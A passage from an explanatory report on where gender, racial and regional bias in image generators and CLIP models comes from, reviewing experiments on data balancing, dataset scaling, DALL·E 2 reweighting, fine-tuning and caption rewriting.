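These numbers are low, but most are well above the few hundred pictures that Stable Diffusion needed to imitate a single face. The narrow range of photographers may matter more than the number of photographs. Basu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.54) between the number of pictures of a country in LAION and their variety. Norway has more pictures than Mexico but less variety, because so many of Norway's show mountains, views and bridges. The captions for Mexico cover more themes, but these include police and migrants.

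Hall and colleagues found another sign of narrow sources when they compared the generated pictures with Dollar Street, a collection whose photographers sought out poor and remote places, instead of GeoDE. Adding "Africa" to the prompt made the pictures less realistic and less varied when measured against GeoDE, but improved them when measured against Dollar Street. The generated scenes apparently resemble the poorer households in Dollar Street more than the everyday objects that residents photographed for GeoDE. Some real African homes look like the generated ones, but the generators under-represent the others.

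The most direct evidence against narrow sources comes from pictures of Indian cars. Basu and colleagues' caption study compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with real ones from LAION. The generated cars were old and dilapidated, while the real ones varied widely. If the training pictures were varied, a lack of variety in the sources can't be the whole explanation. But the comparison used example pictures and didn't count how many of the real cars were dilapidated. Stable Diffusion 1.3 also had extra training on pictures that had passed the attractiveness filter, which may have favoured picturesque old cars over new ones in car parks.

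Guidance could turn a moderate tendency in the data into a caricature. Suppose 20% of all car pictures show a dirt road, and so do 48% of those whose captions mention Nigeria. In the ideal case, with w = 1:

guided odds = (0.48 / 0.52)² / (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 3.4, or 77% dirt roads

The 48% is invented to match the share in the *GeoDiv* pictures. The example shows that the training pictures can be much less stereotyped than the output.

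To decide between these explanations, researchers would need data on the named group and subject together. For "a car in Nigeria", they would count the distinct training pictures whose captions mention both a car and Nigeria, and find the share of those that show a dirt road. They would also need the same share for all training pictures of cars in Nigeria, regardless of caption, and some record of who took the pictures.

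| What the counts show | Explanation they favour |
|---|---|
| Only a few hundred distinct pictures, and little variety or poor quality in the output | Too few pictures |
| Thousands of pictures, about 77% with dirt roads, mostly by visitors | Narrow sources |
| About 77% where the caption mentions Nigeria, but far fewer among all Nigerian cars | Selective captions |
| Far fewer than 77% even where the caption mentions Nigeria | The generator |

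The caption study gives a rough estimate of the first count. About a third of the captions for cars give a location, and African countries account for 3.8% of located captions across all subjects. If that share holds for cars, a million car captions would include about 12,600 that give a location in Africa, an average of about 230 per country. LAION probably contains many more than a million captions about cars, so large countries should have thousands of usable pictures, but small ones may not.

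The share of dirt roads among all pictures of Nigerian cars is harder to measure, because most captions for cars do not give a location. A model could guess the country from the picture, but Basu and colleagues see no reliable way to check such guesses on web datasets, which rarely record where a picture was taken. A model that recognised Nigeria by dirt roads would also overestimate their share.

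## Whether more data or balanced data removes the bias

The most direct way to test whether training data cause a bias is to change the data, retrain the model and see whether the bias changes. However, most changes to a dataset alter several things at once. Deleting pictures of men raises women's share, but it can also change which jobs the remaining men do and which words the remaining captions contain. An experiment can therefore show that the data matter without showing whether the bias came from under-representation, a stereotype or selective captions.

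### Balancing a billion training pairs

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, a dataset Google collected from the web. They trained some models only on the original data, some only on a balanced version, and some on one and then the other.

To balance the data, an image classifier looked for perceived gender and occupation in each picture, and a text search looked for them in each caption. An algorithm then gave every pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which set its chance of staying in the dataset. The weights had to meet two conditions, within small tolerances ε:

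|E[q(sₖ − πₖ)]| ≤ ε₁

|E[q(sₖ − πₖ)yᵣ]| ≤ ε₂

As in the definitions of the two biases, sₖ indicates membership of group k, πₖ is the group's target share, and yᵣ indicates an occupation. The first condition requires each group's overall share to equal its target. The second requires the same within each occupation, which removes the association between gender and occupation.

Suppose a dataset shows 500 men and 500 women, and 90 of the men and 10 of the women are engineers. The largest balanced subset keeps all 10 female engineers and 10 of the male ones. That leaves 410 men in other jobs, so 80 of the 490 women in other jobs must also be removed. The result has 840 people but only 20 engineers instead of 100. In the real data, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could meet their conditions while keeping about 90% of the pairs.

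The method only removes image-caption pairs, so it adds no pictures of women in any job, and any fall in bias cannot be due to extra pictures. But the method treats gender words in captions the same way as gender in pictures, so it should also have reduced selective captioning for the occupations it covered. It therefore changed shares, associations and captions together.

### A quick repair and a slow one

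To measure representation bias, the team showed the models 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard test set of pictures mostly unrelated to people. They compared how strongly each model matched the pictures with "man" and with "woman". A picture of a teapot, for example, should produce no preference for either word. Training for longer on the original data did not reduce the preference, but balancing the data did.

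To measure association bias, the researchers used three sets of photographs of people. For each occupation, the model chose between the occupation's name and an empty label, and the researchers compared the average results for men and women. Longer training on the original data made this bias worse, while balancing the data reduced it.

Representation bias depended heavily on which data came last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. A model trained on the original data for the first 90% lost much of its general preference after switching to balanced data, and a model that switched the other way regained it. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, regardless of whether that time came first or last.

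One possible reason is that a general preference for one gender is a single tendency that a small adjustment can shift, while associations with dozens of occupations depend on many separate details. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not test this explanation. They advise balancing the data from the start, because later fine-tuning removes less of the association bias.

If generators behave in the same way, a developer who fine-tunes a finished model on balanced portraits could get an even split for "a person" while most of the skew for "an engineer" remained. Testing only "a person" would then make the fine-tuning look more effective than it was. The last stage of training could also have a disproportionate influence on who appears by default. For later versions of Stable Diffusion, that stage used pictures that had passed the attractiveness filter.

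However, CLIP does not generate images, so it never has to fill in details of a person's appearance that a prompt leaves out. The findings apply most directly to generators that use CLIP as their text encoder, but even in those, the image network learns separately from its own data.

### Adding "computer" and "briefcase"

Balancing gender within occupations leaves indirect links in place, such as the one between pilots and machinery. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore used a language model to list 42 things that might connect gender with jobs, including "computer", "briefcase", "tools" and "sewing". In a third version of the data, they removed the correlation between gender and these proxies as well.

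This reduced representation bias further in some models, especially those with larger internal representations and more training. But association bias was worse than with the simpler balancing, probably because the algorithm had more conditions than it could satisfy and so met those on occupations less exactly. According to the paper's appendix, balancing an incomplete list of proxies can even strengthen the link it is supposed to break.

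The team also trained two versions of SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on 10 billion examples each. Both used pairs in which the text closely matched the picture, and one used data balanced with the proxies. The team then showed each model pictures of one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman for the most skewed occupation.

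| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

A gap of 38.8 points means that the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. After balancing, it still did so about 65% of the time. Most of the association remained, although the training data, according to its labels, no longer linked gender with the listed occupations.

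The data may still be a cause of the bias. The classifier and the text search must have missed some people and jobs, and the pictures may contain associations that no one thought to list. The proxies may also have weakened the correction, as they did in the smaller models. But the result is evidence against the idea that equalising the number of men and women in each job would be enough to remove the bias.

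Balancing did not make the CLIP models measurably worse at telling men from women. They became better at classifying objects but worse at matching captions with pictures, many of which show people. This happened because the algorithm mostly removed pictures of people, including about a quarter of those in which a detector had found an adult. Removing pictures of people at random had the same effect. Balancing did not reduce the general quality of SigLIP, which was trained on better data.

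### From 400 million pairs to 2 billion

If the problem is too few pictures, a dataset five times as large should help even if each group's share stays the same. LAION allows a rough test because OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, includes models of the same design trained on either LAION-400M or the roughly 2 billion English image-text pairs in LAION-5B. The smaller dataset is a subset of the larger one, according to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), by Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues.

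*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on photographs of 597 volunteers, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. The models had to choose among eight labels, including "human being", "criminal", "suspicious person" and several kinds of ape. The table shows how often they labelled men "criminal". L/14 is a larger model than B/16 and B/32.

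| Men labelled "criminal" | B/16, 400M | B/16, 2B | B/32, 400M | B/32, 2B | L/14, 400M | L/14, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89% | 49% | 99% | 80% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino | 84% | 38% | 98% | 51% | 2% | 71% |
| White | 63% | 27% | 89% | 33% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian | 42% | 10% | 89% | 10% | 0% | 29% |

More data made the label much more common in the large model and less common in both smaller ones. The paper's abstract reports increases of 65% and 69% for Black and Latino men in the large model, but these are percentage points, and the label became about six times as common for Black men.

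Even in the large model, the change is less dramatic than it looks, because the larger dataset mostly replaced one insulting label with another. For Black men, "criminal" gained about 63 points, "suspicious person" lost about 65, and "human being" gained only one.

The smaller models did not clearly improve either. After training on more data, B/32 labelled fewer men in every group as criminals, but the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 to 46 percentage points. Whether the larger dataset helped therefore depends on whether bias is measured by how often the model applies such labels or by the difference between groups.

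The datasets differed in their captions as well as their size. LAION's curators required a CLIP similarity score of at least 0.3 for the smaller dataset but only 0.28 for the larger, which let in captions that fitted their pictures less well. Mozilla Foundation's *As AI Companies Scale LLM Datasets, They Scale Hate Too* reports 12% more hateful and stereotyped content in the larger dataset. This is presumably a rate, since the larger dataset has five times as many pairs. Birhane and colleagues add that training settings outside their control probably affected the results, and that different labels could have reversed the results.

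Their findings also overlap with those of an earlier paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation. The earlier paper reported that the share of Black women labelled "criminal" rose from 21.2% to 41.3%, almost exactly the later figures for the large model.

### A claim that the numbers only partly support

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) makes a similar comparison using OpenCLIP. It tests a small and a large model on FairFace and on PATA, a set of pictures of people in everyday scenes. For each model and test set, it measures gender and racial differences in three kinds of label. With the larger training dataset, bias rose in 14 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 10, although the paper states that every measure got worse.

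Their score is the relative difference between two groups. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the score is 0.5, because the first figure is 50% higher. For race, they average the scores over all pairs of groups. These are the scores for crime labels.

| Model and pictures | Gender, 400M | Gender, 2B | Race, 400M | Race, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, FairFace | 0.45 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 1.30 |
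| Large, FairFace | 2.18 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 4.02 |
| Small, PATA | 1.86 | 1.98 | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Large, PATA | 3.10 | 1.24 | 2.18 | 4.64 |

Six of these eight comparisons got worse, so the claim fits crime labels better than it fits the other traits. But the models applied crime labels to only 3% to 8% of the pictures, and a relative score can change a lot when both percentages are small. The overall share of pictures with crime labels did not rise in any of the four cases.

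The source of the data mattered at least as much as its size. OpenAI's CLIP and the smaller OpenCLIP models each learned from about 400 million image-text pairs. On FairFace, the large OpenAI model had a gender score of 0.23 for crime, compared with 2.18 for the large OpenCLIP model trained on LAION data, but its racial score was nearly twice as high (5.28 against 2.76). The number of pairs cannot explain these differences, though how the developers trained the models may explain some of them. Similarly, Ghate and colleagues found that the choice of training data predicted bias across 131 CLIP models and 26 datasets.

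### What extra data does improve

A much larger survey found some evidence that more data helps. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models, including many relatives of CLIP. In one test, models judged whether celebrities had blond hair. Blond men are the rarest group in that test, and models usually do worst on them. Models trained on larger datasets tended to do better on their worst group (rank correlation 0.57).

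On another test, Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on curated datasets scored up to 25 points higher than models trained on unfiltered datasets of similar size, but that test used cars pasted onto misleading backgrounds. The models differed in many ways besides their data, so neither result isolates the effect of size or curation.

The hair-colour result measures whether a model can recognise an unusual combination, not whether it links a group with crime. More pictures could improve recognition without changing that link. They could also teach a model subtler prejudices. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* studied 43 CLIP models and found that only those trained on the largest dataset reproduced people's impressions of traits that a face cannot reveal, such as trustworthiness.

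Shrinking a dataset has mixed effects too. *FairDeDup* (2024) compared CLIP-style models trained on LAION-400M with and without its near-duplicate pictures. Removing the near-duplicates strengthened some biases and weakened others. Changing the procedure to take fairness into account improved the results in nearly every case, so it mattered which pictures were removed.

### How OpenAI reweighted DALL·E 2's data

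The best evidence from generators comes from OpenAI's filters for violent and sexual pictures. A test model trained on the filtered data drew almost only men for "a ceo". The filters made the word "woman" rarer in the captions by more than they did "man", but word counts are only a proxy for how many pictures of women the filters removed.

To undo the damage, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. Each picture's weight in training was then

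weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts as much as four pictures with a weight of 1. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier because a strong one might have learned the filter's exact rule, rather than only the broad kinds of picture that the filter had removed too often.

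Suppose the original data showed 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the filters removed 60 of the men and 140 of the women. The share of women would fall from 50% to about 48%. An ideal classifier based only on gender would give each woman a weight of about 1.05 and each man about 0.96, which restores the even split.

The weights have the same effect as repeating the existing pictures of women and add no new ones, yet after further training with them the model behaved much more like the unfiltered version. The number of distinct pictures therefore cannot explain the change in who appeared. But the filters had probably removed women from some kinds of scene more than others, and the weights would have restored those scenes too, so the experiment changed both women's share of the data and the scenes associated with them. The text of the captions stayed the same, although the weights changed how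 much each caption counted.

OpenAI aimed to restore the mixture that existed before filtering. The unfiltered model had also drawn more men than women as chief executives, and OpenAI did not intend the weights to correct that.

OpenAI's repair clearly improved results for "a ceo" by fine-tuning an already trained model, whereas fine-tuning did little to change associations with jobs in the CLIP experiments. The filters may have mainly reduced women's overall share, which would be quick to restore. Generators may also lose associations more easily than CLIP does, or the fine-tuning may have been long, but OpenAI did not say how long it trained the model.

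Loosening the filters for DALL·E 3 changed both the number of training pictures and women's share of them. According to OpenAI, the people the model generated tended to be white, young and female unless further measures were taken. Women were evidently not scarce in the output as a whole, but this is little evidence of how often they appeared in pictures of any particular job. The looser filters may not have caused the tendency to show women, because OpenAI describes the same tendency in DALL·E 2.

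OpenAI made two later fixes outside the training data, so they don't show how balancing the data affects bias. In 2022, the company changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were then 12 times more likely to say that its pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to the prompt.

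### Fine-tuning a finished generator

Retraining a large generator from scratch is often too expensive, so researchers look for ways to adjust existing ones. The survey by Smith and colleagues describes a 2023 method by Shen and colleagues that uses low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of trainable numbers to a network and leaves the original ones fixed. The method trains the added numbers to move the mix of people in the generated pictures towards a chosen target. Unified Concept Editing, another method in the survey, calculates new values for the layers that connect the prompt with the picture.

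Both methods change the generator but leave the original pictures, associations and captions as they were, so their success would provide little evidence about the cause of the bias. A developer could use the same adjustment to correct a skew whether it came from missing pictures, selective captions or guidance.

Such methods do give some evidence about whether the original data had too few examples of a group. Adjusting a generator slightly towards a target share gives it few, if any, new examples of what the group looks like. If it then draws convincing and varied female engineers, it must have learned most of what it needed from the original data.

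An experiment that changed only the prompt supports the same inference. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) used a language model to replace a prompt such as "a doctor" with several versions that named different groups, in proportions the user could choose. This moved the skin tones in the pictures towards the stated target in all four generators they tested. Those generators could already draw darker-skinned doctors but seldom did unless the prompt asked for them.

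Nizam and Davis point out that fine-tuning can also reduce picture quality or make a model lose other things it has learned. Reducing one bias can worsen another. Al Sahili and colleagues tried Bias Prompts, which removes gender and race from CLIP's representation of a text without retraining. On FairFace, it reduced the gender score for crime in the large LAION-400M model from 2.18 to 0.12 but raised the racial score from 2.76 to 4.31.

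### Rewriting the captions

Most of these interventions changed more than one possible cause, as the table shows.

| Intervention | Groups' shares | Distinct pictures | Links between groups and roles | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing CLIP's data | Equalised | About 10% fewer | Weakened | Gender words balanced too |
| Enlarging LAION | Unknown | Five times as many | Unknown | Looser match, more hateful text |
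| Filtering DALL·E 2's data | Fewer women | About 5% fewer | Probably changed | "Woman" became rarer |
| Reweighting DALL·E 2's data | Largely restored | No change | Probably restored | Text unchanged, weights changed |
| Fine-tuning towards a target | No change to original data | No change to original data | No change to original data | No change to original data |
| Removing gender words | No change | No change | No change in the pictures | Changed |

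Only rewriting the captions could test selective captioning by itself, because the pictures stay the same. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues came close to such a test when they replaced words such as "female" and "she" with "person" and "the person" and trained CLIP on the result. This avoided most of the changes in quality that came from deleting pictures of people. But they used the experiment to study quality and did not report its effect on bias.

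Mentioning gender equally often for women and men would be better than removing every gender word, because a generator needs some captions that say "female mechanic" to follow a prompt that asks for one. In the earlier example of 1,000 mechanics, 200 of them women, women make up only about 10% of the pictures whose original captions don't mention gender. If new captions mention gender for a random half of each group, the other half will show 100 women and 400 men. Women's share rises to 20%, the same as in the full set of pictures, and 100 captions still say "female mechanic".

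Using a model to write the new captions could bring stereotypes back. When Girrbach and colleagues checked their gender classifier by hand, they found that it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. A captioning model that did the same might call every mechanic in overalls and a welding mask a man. The captions would then mention gender equally often for men and women but get it wrong more often for women.

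Researchers could run a cleaner experiment with the labels that Girrbach and colleagues made for LAION-400M. They could train the same generator twice on the same pictures, once with the original captions and once with captions that mention gender equally often for men and women. If the new captions raised the share of women among mechanics drawn for a neutral prompt from 10% to 20%, for example, selective captions would account for the difference. A third training run, with the new captions and equal numbers of male and female mechanics, would show how much of the remaining skew came from the pictures.
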